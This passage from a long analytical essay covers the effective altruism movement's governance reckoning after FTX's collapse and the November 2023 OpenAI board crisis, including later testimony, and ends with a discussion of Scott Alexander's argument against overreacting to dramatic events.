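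EV's caution was reasonable in the first months, but the reasons for it weakened. The danger of influencing witnesses ended when Mintz finished its work, and the dispute with FTX's creditors ended with the settlement that December. The remaining concerns about privacy and new lawsuits justify withholding names and documents, but they do not easily explain why CEA could not say in a few paragraphs what its board had considered in 2018 or 2019.

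Robinson was unsure whether the restrictions had been a mistake. He thought they might have protected people from undeserved lawsuits but had seriously damaged the community's efforts to understand what had happened. He and his colleagues had suspected all along that the policy was too strict, and when they pressed their lawyers, they often found that the advice was broader than necessary. They had also repeatedly underestimated how long the policy would have to last.

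### The Charity Commission's findings

The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, opened an inquiry into EV's British arm on 19 December 2022. *Regulator investigates charity linked to failed cryptocurrency platform*, its announcement the following month, stressed that the Commission had so far seen no sign of wrongdoing by the trustees.

According to the Charity Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2024), published in May, the trustees had acted "diligently and quickly" after the collapse. They set aside the money from FTX and excluded the two trustees with FTX connections from decisions about the bankruptcy. The two were Beckstead, who had been running the FTX Foundation while on EV's board, and MacAskill, who had been advising the Future Fund.

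The report is more critical of the years before. It was not always clear whether these two trustees were acting for EV or for the FTX Foundation. Until October 2022, EV did not require new trustees to disclose possible conflicts of interest and gave no formal training on the subject. It had financial rules but did not follow them or review them regularly as its income grew, and it had no dedicated finance team until 2022. The inquiry found no evidence that any trustee had acted against the charity's interests or that a conflict over FTX's money had gone unmanaged.

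Effective Ventures (2024) welcomed this as a finding of "no wrongdoing", which fairly summarises the verdict on the trustees' conduct but omits the weaknesses. The Commission's inquiry was limited to whether the trustees had protected a British charity and its money, and its report does not discuss what anyone heard about Alameda in 2018.

### The case for a public investigation

In April 2024 Rebecca Kagan explained in *Quick Update on Leaving the Board of EV* (Kagan, 2024) that she had resigned from EV's American board the year before because of "significant disagreements" with the board and the movement's leaders over their conduct before and after the collapse. She wrote that some leaders had ignored warning signs about Bankman-Fried, promoted him as a good person, and then shown no interest in reforms or investigations. She wanted an outside inquiry with published results. Her criticism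 carried more weight than most because she had seen EV's response from the inside, though she gave few details.

Rob Bensinger, a forum member who had also been asking for an inquiry, passed on an explanation from someone involved in the movement's response. According to this source, leaders had been exhausted, law firms were poorly suited to such a broad question, and old confidentiality agreements were an obstacle. Investigators also could not promise witnesses secrecy if a court might later demand their notes. Many leaders believed they already knew what had happened and found it rather boring. The source did not think they were mainly protecting anyone's reputation, but Habryka replied to Bensinger's summary that he definitely did not believe that part.

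The best argument against an inquiry came from a commenter who asked readers to imagine a bank that relied on its executives hearing rumours of fraud. If someone robbed it, the commenter argued, people would install proper controls rather than study how the executives could have interpreted the rumours better. The commenter thought an inquiry into who had heard what about Bankman-Fried would be a mistake for the same reason, and proposed that companies run by effective altruists voluntarily adopt some of the rules for publicly listed firms.

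Habryka replied that this was why he wanted an investigation. He thought leaders still relied on rumours and would keep doing so until someone showed in detail how this had failed. Another commenter said "rumour" was the wrong word for testimony from people who had worked with Bankman-Fried and seen him be dishonest. This commenter also wanted to know whether any leader had suspected he was untrustworthy but judged him worth backing anyway. Finding this out would do little to prevent the next fraud, but it would help people decide whom to trust to run the movement.

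The disagreement was partly about goals. Someone who mainly wants to prevent fraud needs better controls, which can be adopted without establishing who said what in 2018. But someone deciding whether to keep following the same leaders needs to know how those leaders behaved, and accounting rules don't provide that information.

In July 2024, AnonymousEAForumAccount published a post setting out the conflicts between the leaders' statements and press reports. The post called it "incredibly unlikely" that any leader had known of the massive fraud or should have anticipated it, but objected to how leaders described the reforms. Robinson had told the Washington Post that the replacement of board members and staff was part of an institutional reform, although Kagan had left because she thought reform was lacking. Habryka said he had repeatedly asked whether anyone had lost a job over FTX and had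 heard of no cases.

A commenter under AnonymousEAForumAccount's post asked leaders who thought an inquiry was unnecessary to at least argue for this in public. Robinson did so in October, arguing that people with sensitive information would talk only if the investigator kept the details vague, and that vague findings would not restore trust. He also thought sceptics would not believe an investigator from inside the movement, and that an outsider would struggle to understand it. Neither EV nor CEA planned another investigation.

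These difficulties are real, but they apply to the most ambitious kind of inquiry. Without confidential information, an investigator could still establish when Bankman-Fried joined CEA's board, why he left and whether the trustees wrote anything down. CEA could publish this itself, and readers could compare it with what TIME and Semafor had reported.

Nobody appears to have published a full investigation by December 2026. The proposal for one seems to have been dropped, although its supporters were never persuaded that it was a bad idea.

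### Reform without a retrospective

In April 2023, Julia Wise, who worked on community problems at CEA, and Ozzie Gooen, who ran a small research institute, announced a separate task force on reforming the movement. Sam Donald of Open Philanthropy joined them. In *Seeking expertise to improve EA organizations*, Wise and Gooen (2023) said the task force would not be a retrospective on FTX.

Wise, Gooen and Donald finished their review in November 2023 and published it as *Project on organizational reforms in EA* (2023). It drew on about 20 interviews with people in six countries. The project took the equivalent of roughly two months' work by one person, most of it done by Wise. They had first called it the "EA reform taskforce", but came to regret the name because it made the project sound bigger and more official than it was. They advised two large organisations on their boards and produced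 guidance on whistleblowing and on conflicts of interest in grantmaking. Few of the other ideas they considered were clear improvements, since thoughtful people often disagreed about whether a reform would help or do harm.

In *Further possible projects on EA reform*, Wise and Gooen (2023) listed projects they had left undone, including an investigation into FTX, a permanent team to vet donors and organisations, a code of conduct for leaders, and a kind of chief operating officer for the whole movement. Wise also listed an alternative to her own team at CEA for handling complaints about people who ran or funded it. There is little sign that anyone took up these larger proposals.

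The reforms inside organisations went further. Everyone who sat on EV's two boards at the time of the collapse had left by October 2024, though some left because of exhaustion or unrelated disputes. EV hired chief executives, lawyers and more experienced finance staff. It made whistleblowing easier and began asking board members to declare conflicts of interest whenever they voted. Robinson concluded that the movement undervalued professional experience compared with intelligence and shared values. Two readers who had reviewed EV's problems were less sure, because they had found about as many cases where outside experts did worse as where they did better.

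The largest change was EV's decision to break itself up. Most of its projects wanted to leave, and part-time board members had struggled to supervise so many organisations. Rob Gledhill, EV's British chief executive, denied that the Charity Commission had asked for the break-up. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) said in *CEA is spinning out of Effective Ventures* that independence would let it build operations and governance suited to its own needs. Giving What We Can completed its departure in August 2024, and 80,000 Hours later did the same.

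Separate organisations can still share many leaders. The new boards of 80,000 Hours included CEA's chief operating officer, who had previously served on EV's board, and a member of Open Philanthropy's staff. The break-up stops a lawsuit against one project from threatening the rest, but it does less to protect them from a mistaken view that all their leaders share.

### Who leads effective altruism

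The demand for an account got nowhere partly because nobody clearly had the job of giving one. Bankman-Fried's critics at Alameda had complained to individual leaders, and it was unclear which of them, if any, should have acted. Some people assumed CEA's community health team would handle such warnings. A commenter under MacAskill's reflections explained that the team mostly dealt with conflicts between people, was short of staff and was not equipped to judge whether a business was well run. Another thought the obvious person was Beckstead, who had experience as a grantmaker and became president of the FTX Foundation in November 2021.

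In *Decision making and decentralisation in EA*, MacAskill (2023) had argued that the movement was in "the worst of both worlds", because outsiders saw it as a single organisation but it had no clear way to make decisions as one. At the time he leaned towards more decentralisation. He planned to leave EV's board and insisted that he was not the movement's leader. By April 2024 he thought that someone should take responsibility for managing the movement, and that it should be CEA under Robinson, who had become its chief executive that year.

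Kagan also wanted the movement to say who, if anyone, led it and what those leaders were responsible for. A commenter agreed and proposed that CEA either accept the role or change its name. Otherwise, the commenter warned, people would wait for CEA to act in a crisis, while CEA could always say that this was not its job. Someone else doubted that the break-up of EV had spread power very widely, because many of the separate organisations still depended on Open Philanthropy.

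The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) kept its name and moved towards accepting the role of the movement's leader. In October 2024 Robinson wrote of its "stewardship" of effective altruism, and in CEA's *Building sustainable momentum* he set out plans for much more ambitious goals from 2027. But anyone can call themselves an effective altruist, and CEA has no authority over the organisations that left EV or the donors who fund most of them. People still disagree about whether the movement should have a leader, and CEA has a claim to the position mostly because nobody else has sought it.

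## The OpenAI board crisis and its first interpretations

By the autumn of 2023, Effective Ventures had the result of its FTX investigation but had not yet announced it. On 17 November one of its British trustees, Tasha McCauley, joined three other OpenAI directors in firing the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. Five days later she was leaving the board and Altman was set to return.

### Five days in November

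A non-profit controlled OpenAI's business. The non-profit's directors had a duty to its mission of making sure that advanced AI benefits all of humanity, and investors could not vote them out. Six people sat on the board that month. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman and Greg Brockman, the board's chair, who ran the company, and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The three independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, head of the website Quora; Helen Toner, who studied AI policy at Georgetown University; and McCauley, a robotics engineer and entrepreneur.

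On the Friday, Sutskever and the independent directors fired Altman and removed Brockman as chair, and Brockman quit in protest. The directors said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board, which had kept it from doing its job, as Fortune (2023) reported. They gave no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Microsoft, the largest investor, learned of the decision only moments before the public did.

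Murati spent the weekend trying to bring Altman back while the directors looked for a replacement. On Sunday night they appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming company Twitch, and told staff in a memo that removing Altman was the "only path to advance and defend the mission". Microsoft offered Altman a new AI division. On Monday more than 500 of OpenAI's roughly 700 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Sutskever also signed it and said he regretted his part in the firing.

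On the night of 21 November the two sides agreed in principle that Altman would return under a new board. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, would chair it, with the economist Larry Summers and D'Angelo as the other members. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board.

### A year after FTX

The firing came barely two weeks after Bankman-Fried's conviction, and one of the first comments on the EA Forum pointed out that two of the four directors behind it were associated with effective altruism. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, which had gained a seat on OpenAI's board with its 2017 grant, and McCauley was still an Effective Ventures trustee.

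"It's another SBF situation," one member wrote, complaining that effective altruists had again gained control of billions of dollars and behaved irresponsibly. Another thought it was too early to say, and suspected that Sutskever had started the crisis. This member noted that the directors had a duty to keep OpenAI valuable only where that served its mission, so firing Altman might have been the responsible choice even if it turned out badly.

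When Altman returned, a forum member posted the news and wrote in the title that the EAs were out of the board. A reader asked people to "avoid phrasing things in ways as tribal as this", since nobody knew what had happened. Someone else replied that the phrase was accurate, and that the news mattered to the forum because Toner and McCauley also sat on the boards of important effective altruist organisations. The original poster changed the title after learning that Summers had some sympathy for the movement. Another commenter pointed out that, according to press reports, some OpenAI executives had explicitly aimed to get the effective altruists off the board because they worried that the press would portray the company's leaders as "a bunch of effective altruists".

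### The story of a coup

People called the firing a coup almost immediately. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley later testified that she and other directors had heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". When staff used the word to Sutskever at a meeting just after the firing, he said that they could call it that, but that he disagreed because the board was doing its duty to the non-profit's mission.

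Critics of effective altruism soon gave a fuller account, saying that directors who were frightened of AI had used their seats to stop OpenAI from building it. Others wondered what the directors had seen. Mollman (2023) reported that Elon Musk, who had helped recruit Sutskever in 2015, asked what had scared Sutskever so much.

The theory was plausible at first. *OpenAI*, a commentary from the Swiss business school IMD, noted that all three departing directors were known to worry about the harm AI could do. Reporters had also heard that staff were arguing about whether the company was developing AI safely enough. Then it emerged that Toner had told executives that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with its mission.

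But Shear wrote on his first day that he had checked the reasons before taking the job, and that the board "did not remove Sam over any specific disagreement on safety". Brad Lightcap, an OpenAI executive on the other side of the dispute, told staff the same. The votes also fit the theory poorly, since Toner and McCauley had only two of the six and could not have removed anyone without Sutskever and D'Angelo. One forum member noted that D'Angelo had worked with Moskovitz at Facebook and sat on the board of Moskovitz's software company, Asana, but these business ties are not evidence of his opinion of effective altruism.

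Toner's remark sounds worse without its context. Executives had told the directors that OpenAI would collapse unless Altman returned, and that its collapse would betray the mission. She answered that the collapse would not necessarily betray it. A non-profit's director has to be able to say this, because otherwise any chief executive could win an argument by threatening to wreck the organisation. Marcus pointed out in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection* that when the directors had to choose, they gave up their own power and let the company survive.

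### A fight over honesty and control

Zvi Mowshowitz published a different reconstruction within days. He thought Altman had started the fight by trying to remove Toner, and that the board had fired him in response.

In October, Toner and two colleagues had published a paper on how governments and companies can show that they mean what they promise. It compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic, which had held back its own chatbot. Altman told her that criticism from a director was dangerous while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. He then spoke to other directors one by one about replacing her. When the directors discussed these conversations with each other, some concluded that he had misrepresented what their colleagues thought. A person familiar with Altman's view told the New Yorker that he admitted being "ham-fisted" in trying to replace her but denied trying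 to manipulate the board.

Toner's seat mattered because the board was evenly divided. Altman could rely on his own vote and Brockman's, and he apparently believed he had Sutskever's too, which would have made the split three to three. The two sides had been unable to agree on new directors. Without Toner, Altman would have had a three-to-two majority and could have filled the empty seats with allies. But Sutskever had turned against him, so for a short time there were four votes to fire him.

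Readers on LessWrong asked why this called for such haste. With four votes out of six, the directors could have refused to remove Toner, appointed more people who agreed with them, or removed Altman from the board while keeping him as CEO. One commenter asked whether anyone should make such a big decision if they feared that talking to Altman would change their mind. The usual answer was that the majority might not last, and Sutskever did change sides within three days. That is a good reason to vote quickly, but it does not explain why the directors said so little afterwards.

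The conflict also predated the October paper. In *Before Altman's ouster, OpenAI's board was divided and feuding*, Willison highlighted a New York Times report that the directors had been quarrelling for more than a year, partly over who should fill vacant seats. According to the same report, the researchers who left to found Anthropic had first asked the board to push Altman out.

### The directors' silence

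Even people who thought Altman deserved to be fired were baffled by how the directors did it. Companies often part with a chief executive quietly, usually because both sides have agreed to protect each other's reputation. In *OpenAI announces new members to board of directors*, an EA Forum thread from March 2024, a commenter pointed out that this reason doesn't apply to a sudden dismissal that the chief executive contests. The commenter had spoken to a couple of employees and believed that their complaint about being kept uninformed was sincere.

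Several explanations circulated for the board's silence. The directors may have followed lawyers who told them to say nothing, or may have thought that a list of small deceptions would seem unconvincing because people tend to judge such a list by its weakest item. Keach Hagey's March 2025 reporting for the Wall Street Journal, which Mowshowitz discussed in *OpenAI #12*, provided a third explanation. Much of the board's evidence had come from Murati, and the directors kept quiet largely to protect her. Yet they asked her to replace Altman without telling her why they had fired him, and she then turned against them.

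This makes the silence easier to understand, but it was still a serious mistake. The directors were relying on Murati to hold the company together, and she could hardly defend a decision that nobody had explained to her. Toner was also under pressure. That December, Robison (2023) reported her saying that a company lawyer had tried to intimidate her.

### What the board seats were worth

A fourth interpretation was that the community had been wrong to think a few board seats could make an AI company safe. One forum member wrote that effective altruists had tried to "play politics" with Altman by giving him money and credibility "without first having high justifiable trust in him", mostly refraining from criticising him, and then attacking without warning. The same person asked which of these actions people still endorsed, and whether the lesson was to play politics better or to be more principled.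 Another member hoped the defeat might push people worried about AI to oppose the companies openly, which could work better than trying to influence them from within.

The directors had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive, but they couldn't make the staff stay or Microsoft keep funding the company. OpenAI had lost $540 million in 2022 on revenue of less than $30 million, and it ran its models in Microsoft's data centres. Once Microsoft had offered Altman a job, employees could follow him there, and the board risked being left with a company that had few staff and little money.

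Toner and McCauley, who had joined the board hoping that OpenAI's structure could be a model for others, came to a similar conclusion. In *AI firms mustn't govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI's board* (2024), they wrote that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives" and called for regulation. According to Business Insider, they also stood by their decision to remove Altman.

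Mowshowitz put less blame on the structure. He thought the firing would have worked if the directors had explained themselves from the start, and that OpenAI could have carried on under someone else. Later testimony in Musk's lawsuit counts against this view. A former employee who had worked on AI safety told the jury that she signed the staff letter only because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she trusted even less. A better explanation from the board would not have removed that fear. But she was one of hundreds who signed, and others might have stayed loyal if the board had given them reasons.

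### The law firm's review

As part of the settlement, Taylor and Summers oversaw an outside review of the firing. They chose the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and went through more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024, OpenAI published a summary of the findings and announced that Altman would rejoin the board.

WilmerHale found that the directors had fired Altman because they no longer trusted him, and that their public statement had described their reasons accurately. Concerns about product safety and security, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances had not led to the decision. The directors had acted in a hurry, without warning the people most affected, making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to answer. They were entitled to fire him, but his conduct "did not mandate removal". Taylor told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith and had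 not foreseen the turmoil, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024).

These findings weaken the coup theory, especially because they came from a committee with no reason to protect effective altruists. The findings fit well with the view that the directors had a genuine complaint but handled it badly. The remark about removal means only that the board could properly have kept Altman; it could still have been right to fire him.

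OpenAI did not publish the full report, so outsiders could not check how WilmerHale weighed the complaints. Toner and McCauley were unhappy with the outcome. In a statement quoted in Techlife News' *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024), they said they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable".

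### Toner's examples

On a podcast that May, Toner said that Altman had for years withheld information from the board, misrepresented what was happening at the company and in some cases lied outright (Fortune, 2024). She said the directors had learned about ChatGPT from Twitter, and that Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's Startup Fund, although he presented himself as a director with no financial interest in the company. She also said he had given them inaccurate information several times about the company's few formal safety processes.

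The ChatGPT example is the weakest. OpenAI had released the product as a low-key experiment, built on a model that had been available to outside developers for months. Some employees bet on how many people would try it in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. The fund is harder to dismiss. OpenAI said it had put the fund in Altman's name because this was the quickest way to start, and that he had no personal investment in it. Forum members wondered how someone can own a fund without having an interest in it, and why he hadn't told the board.

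One reader accepted all the examples but still thought the directors had been wrong, because they could have opened an investigation, asked Altman to respond in writing, checked his answers against the facts and set conditions for him. If that failed, they could have publicly asked him to resign. WilmerHale had made much the same criticism. The likely reply is that Altman would have used the time to win over Sutskever or remove Toner, but an investigation would have given the directors something to show the staff.

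Toner's third example also involved both honesty and safety. Hagey reported that Altman had told the board that a joint safety panel had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, and that Toner found it had approved only one. A director who thinks AI could be catastrophic has more reason than most to mind being misled about this. McCauley testified in 2026 that her doubts about the board's oversight had grown as the stakes for AI safety were about to rise. So the directors objected to Altman's conduct, but worry about AI probably made some of them less willing to tolerate it. That is compatible with WilmerHale's finding, and very different from plotting to stop the company's work.

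### The exit agreements

In the same month, Kelsey Piper revealed that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement not to criticise the company for the rest of their lives. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes her as saying that even admitting the agreement existed would break it. Those who refused to sign risked losing equity they had already earned, which could be worth millions of dollars. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI, had been prepared to give up his equity to keep his freedom to speak.

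Altman replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He said he was embarrassed by the provision and had not known about it. Within days Piper published leaked documents. According to Gizmodo, they suggested that Altman did know, because he and other executives had signed papers containing the threat. OpenAI then released former employees from the agreements, except where the promise not to criticise was mutual.

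A commenter in *Articles about recent OpenAI departures*, an EA Forum thread, called the agreements "intensely contrary to the public interest" and possibly illegal. The agreements also meant that former employees' silence had been very weak evidence in Altman's favour, because staff who stood to lose most of their savings would have kept quiet whether he was honest or not. Before the agreements became known, it had been reasonable to ask of the events of November why, if Altman was so dishonest, hardly any former employees were saying so.

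Altman's denial, followed by papers with his signature, looked much like what Toner had described, although a busy executive can sign a document without reading it closely. The agreements don't show why the board fired him, and no director had mentioned them as a reason.

### What the witnesses swore to

Musk had sued Altman, Brockman and OpenAI, accusing them of abandoning the charitable purpose for which he had given $38 million. The case required several people to answer questions under oath about November 2023. Sutskever was the first to do so, in October 2025, and someone posted his testimony on LessWrong as *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*.

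Sutskever confirmed that he had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors, probably at D'Angelo's request. He began it by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. He wanted the board to fire Altman. He had not sent Altman the memo because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions about removing him, he would "find a way to make them disappear". Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, but had waited until enough of Altman's friends had left the board.

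This supports Mowshowitz's view that the dispute was about honesty and control, but not his claim that Altman started it. Sutskever had wanted Altman gone long before the quarrel over Toner's paper. Toner said on the podcast that the directors were already seriously discussing firing Altman when he tried to remove her. His attempt probably made them act sooner. Sutskever admitted that he had once supported removing Toner because he thought it close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish such a paper.

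Other parts of the deposition were embarrassing for the board. Nearly all of Sutskever's screenshots came from Murati, and he hadn't spoken to most of the people named in the memo. The memo included a story about Altman's departure from an earlier job, which Sutskever had heard from Murati, who had heard it from Lightcap. When OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever why he had not checked, he said, "It didn't occur to me." He thought the directors had rushed because they had no experience of board matters. He had not expected the employees to feel strongly either way.

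Murati's own testimony made up for some of this. Jurors at the trial in spring 2026 watched a recording in which she described Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, 2026). She also confirmed one of the memo's most specific charges. According to *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*, Altman had told her that the legal department saw no need for the safety board to review a new model, but the department's head gave her a different answer when she checked. When asked, she said Altman had not told her the truth.

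Sutskever and Murati are useful witnesses because neither had an obvious reason to help the old board, which both had abandoned within days. Sutskever still had a financial interest in OpenAI and believed the company was probably paying his lawyers.

Altman told the jury that the firing had been an "incredible betrayal" and that the directors had given him little justification for it, according to Quartz (2026). Even his critics concede the second point. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims. But the case was about what OpenAI owed Musk, so the verdict does not settle whether the board should have fired Altman.

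Sutskever's account of a proposal to merge OpenAI with Anthropic gave the strongest new support to those who saw the firing as a coup. He said that on the weekend after the firing, the directors held a call with Anthropic's leaders about a merger that would put Anthropic in charge of OpenAI. He said he was very unhappy about the idea, but the other directors were "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all. Toner publicly denied this. Marketing AI Institute quotes her as saying she had not arranged the call and disagreed that the other directors had supported a merger.

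Nobody seems to dispute that the call took place, and its subject was a remarkable one to discuss with a competitor. But the talks are poor evidence of why the board fired Altman, because they were very short and came after the vote, when the directors urgently needed someone to run the company.

### What people came to believe

The explanation that took hold among effective altruists and rationalists was that the directors had good reason to distrust Altman but badly mishandled his removal, which combined two of the early explanations. In 2025 Mowshowitz went further and wrote that either the board had a duty to fire Altman or its members were lying about what had happened. This leaves out two other possibilities, that the directors were honest but had checked too little and that milder measures would have been enough. Sutskever's testimony later that year made the first more likely than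 it had seemed.

The coup story lasted longer outside the community. In March 2024 a forum member complained that many people held it as a "cached explanation", one they repeated without rethinking it, and blamed effective altruists for explaining themselves poorly. It was still in use a year and a half later, when OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever at his deposition whether Toner had been associated with Open Philanthropy, whether Open Philanthropy was associated with Holden Karnofsky, and whether Karnofsky was married to Daniela Amodei, who helps run Anthropic with her brother. Sutskever agreed to most of this, but none of it was evidence that Toner had acted for Anthropic.

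Requests for a post-mortem did not settle whether the inside strategy had failed. When someone asked in March 2024 what had gone wrong with the movement's involvement in OpenAI, one commenter replied that perhaps nothing had, since people had done their best in a difficult situation. Another thought the answer depended on what a person already believed about AI. People who expected dangerous AI soon would think the mistake was helping OpenAI at all, while others would think it was letting AI safety dominate effective altruism, so that the whole movement suffered when the board failed.

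Individuals gave the fullest answers, Mowshowitz in his posts and Toner and McCauley in their article and testimony. They explained why the board had acted but said much less about what the wider movement should have done differently. It is unclear whether any of the movement's organisations carried out its own review. A commenter in the March thread noted that Toner and McCauley still held two of the five seats on the advisory board of the Centre for the Governance of AI, but did not say what that implied.

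## Whether the two crises teach opposite lessons

In January 2024, while people were still arguing about why the OpenAI board had fired Altman, Scott Alexander, who writes a widely read rationalist blog, suggested that effective altruists were learning too much from their disasters. In *Against Learning From Dramatic Events* (2024), he argued that they had drawn one set of lessons from FTX and then almost the opposite set from OpenAI. bern (2024) posted this part of the essay on the EA Forum on 18 January.

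| Subject | Lesson after FTX | Lesson after OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Suspect chief executives | Speak up early, even without proof | Accuse nobody without proof, or the accusation will look unfair |
| Boards | Companies need strong ones | Very strong ones are dangerous |
| Publicity | Say nothing until a good lawyer approves | Tell your side at once, or everyone will turn against you |
| Ethics | Do the right thing and don't try to outwit everyone | Good intentions fail without skill in company politics |

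Alexander called himself an effective altruist and admitted he was defensive about this example. He did not deny that the movement had made mistakes both times. He thought the right policy lay between the two lists, and that people find it by looking at many cases. Someone who reacts as strongly as possible to one failure will make the opposite mistake next time, and then swing back.

Alexander's main example was whether Covid escaped from a laboratory. Suppose a person thinks the chance of a pandemic escaping from a laboratory is either 33% or 10% per decade, and finds both equally credible. Learning that Covid did so should raise this person's overall estimate from about 21% to 27.5%. Anyone who would ban dangerous virus research at 27.5% should probably want to ban it at 21% too, so the answer matters less than people think. He advised taking a risk seriously before anything happens, and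 not changing course much when something does.

He allowed exceptions for disasters that expose a deeper flaw in someone's picture of the world, or that the person had thought almost impossible. He also thought dramatic events help people who already want a reform to act together, because each can suddenly count on the others. This fits what happened to governance after FTX. Fodor's examples of weak oversight went back to 2009, but it took the collapse to get Effective Ventures to change its boards and finance staff.

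### How far one scandal should move an estimate

One reader complained that Alexander had done the math for pandemics but not for the event he felt defensive about, and asked how many billion-dollar frauds he had expected from effective altruists per decade. Alexander gives no figure in the essay, but the calculation is easy to do with invented numbers.

Suppose the chance of a major donor scandal is either 20% or 10% per decade, with equal probability. The expected rate is 15%. A scandal is twice as likely at the 20% rate, so after one scandal the probability of that rate is two-thirds. The expected rate is then 2/3 × 20% + 1/3 × 10%, or 16.7%, and so small an increase gives little reason to change anything.

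If the two rates are 20% and 1%, the expected rate starts at 10.5%. A scandal is now 20 times as likely under the higher rate as under the lower one, so after a scandal the higher rate is about 95% probable and the expected rate nearly doubles to 19.1%.

In general, the estimate rises by the variance of the possible rates, a measure of how widely they are spread around their average, divided by the old estimate. The rise is 1.7 percentage points in the first example and 8.6 in the second. For a person who starts out 90% sure of the 1% rate, the estimate rises by a larger proportion than in either example, from 2.9% to 14.1%.

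An estimate can also be narrow and far too low. Someone certain that the rate is either 1% or 0.5% would raise their estimate only from 0.75% to 0.83% after a scandal. But they expected a scandal about once in 1,300 years and have just seen one, so they should doubt the whole estimate. Alexander makes an exception for such cases. His advice therefore suits only people whose earlier estimate was fairly narrow and not too low.

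### What the community believed in 2022

Some evidence suggests that informed people's estimates of the risk were roughly right. Metaculus' *Will FTX default on an obligation to hand over their users' assets* (2021) shows a forecast of 2%, with a range of 1% to 5%, from 39 forecasters. This is slightly above the 1.3% that people quoted in the discussion of MacAskill's reflections. Metaculus' *Will Coinbase default on an obligation to hand over their users' assets* shows 3%, so forecasters did not think FTX was riskier than its large American rival. A risk of 2% a year adds up to about 18% over ten years, so anyone who believed this figure and planned for it had little to learn from one default.

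Few people in the movement had planned for FTX's collapse. When Cowen criticised the movement's forecasting afterwards, a forum member answered that effective altruists had "just failed to even consider" the possibility. Some projects at Effective Ventures had spent FTX money before it arrived, which makes sense only if the money is almost certain to come.

The information needed for a better estimate was available. In *Personal reflections on FTX*, MacAskill wrote that fraud is surprisingly common, probably more so in poorly regulated industries, and that white-collar criminals often have good reputations beforehand. A successful crypto investor with no connection to the movement had called Bankman-Fried "a god" when MacAskill asked about him before advising the Future Fund.

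The movement had already had a similar warning. A commenter under MacAskill's post recalled that another crypto billionaire who gave to effective altruism had earlier fallen into disgrace. In February 2021 the Centre for Effective Altruism announced that an outside firm was researching everyone who gave it more than $20,000 a year and another was tracing crypto donations. Someone else doubted that the checks were any stricter for larger gifts, and thought that a donor of tens of millions a year needed a separate investigation.

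So the community of 2022 looks more like the example with rates of 20% and 1%. A few members had sensible estimates of the risk, most had none, and some organisations acted as if the risk did not exist. A large change of mind about big donors was justified. This doesn't justify an equally large change of mind about longtermism or ambition, because the calculation covers only how often donors disgrace themselves.

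Some members said they had expected some kind of trouble. A contributor to *I'm as approving of the EA community now as before the FTX collapse* called the fraud "a negative update in the slack", having always allowed for a few bad surprises because thousands of people were pursuing different aims. Making that allowance is a reasonable way to prepare for dangers nobody has thought of, but it is also easy to claim afterwards that one had made it. A reader of Alexander's essay worried about people who pretend they saw everything coming and so never learn anything.

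Written forecasts are the best protection against this. The forum member who had put the risk of FTX losing customers' money at 10% a year at first remembered the forecast as covering only investors and the Future Fund, and corrected himself after checking his records. His memory had made the forecast less impressive, but most people probably remember their forecasts as better than they were.

Overreaction may also not be the usual mistake. Another reader pointed out that when a company reports unexpectedly good results, its share price often jumps and then keeps rising for a while, which suggests that even people with money at stake react too little at first.

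### What a count of scandals leaves out

The few replies on the EA Forum were mixed. One commenter agreed with Alexander's general point but called his lists "an annoying strawman" of the criticism the movement had received. Another thought FTX had distracted people from the shortage of women and non-white members, a slower and perhaps more serious problem. The commenter compared this to the way charities respond to earthquakes and neglect malaria.

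The more serious objection came from readers of the original essay. One imagined a shop whose daily stock check shows about $200 of theft. If the check misses a $500 theft, the owner learns that the check does not work and can no longer trust the $200 figure. Another reader similarly argued that a news report of sexual harassment may not change anyone's view of how common it is, but can show who did it, how they operated and how they got round the rules meant to stop them.

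FTX gave the movement this kind of information, such as how the complaints from Alameda ended up having no effect. An organisation needs these details to decide what to fix, and a rate of scandals per decade doesn't include them. Alexander's exception for flaws in a person's model covers part of the objection, but he treated such flaws as a minor qualification, and they were most of what there was to learn from FTX.

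Lessons about how something happened can be wrong when they rest on a single case. A commenter in *I'm less approving of the EA community now than before the FTX collapse* had become warier of people who shared a particular set of Bankman-Fried's beliefs, although none seemed bad on its own. One fraud cannot show whether that combination mattered or whether he would have stolen the money anyway.

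Another of Alexander's readers concluded from both crises that effective altruists "aren't very good at reasoning about or acting on institutions". If so, Alexander's lists look contradictory only because he wrote them as narrow rules. This is plausible, since people in both cases misjudged how much control they had. It is less convincing as a judgement on effective altruism, because only two of the four directors who fired Altman had ties to the movement.

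Waiting is one way to avoid drawing the wrong lesson. A week after FTX's bankruptcy, Karnofsky (2022) wrote in *My takes on the FTX situation will (mostly) be cold, not hot* that he wanted a good public discussion of the warning signs but did not want to rush it. This was sensible, although for many people the full discussion never came.

### Playing politics better or less

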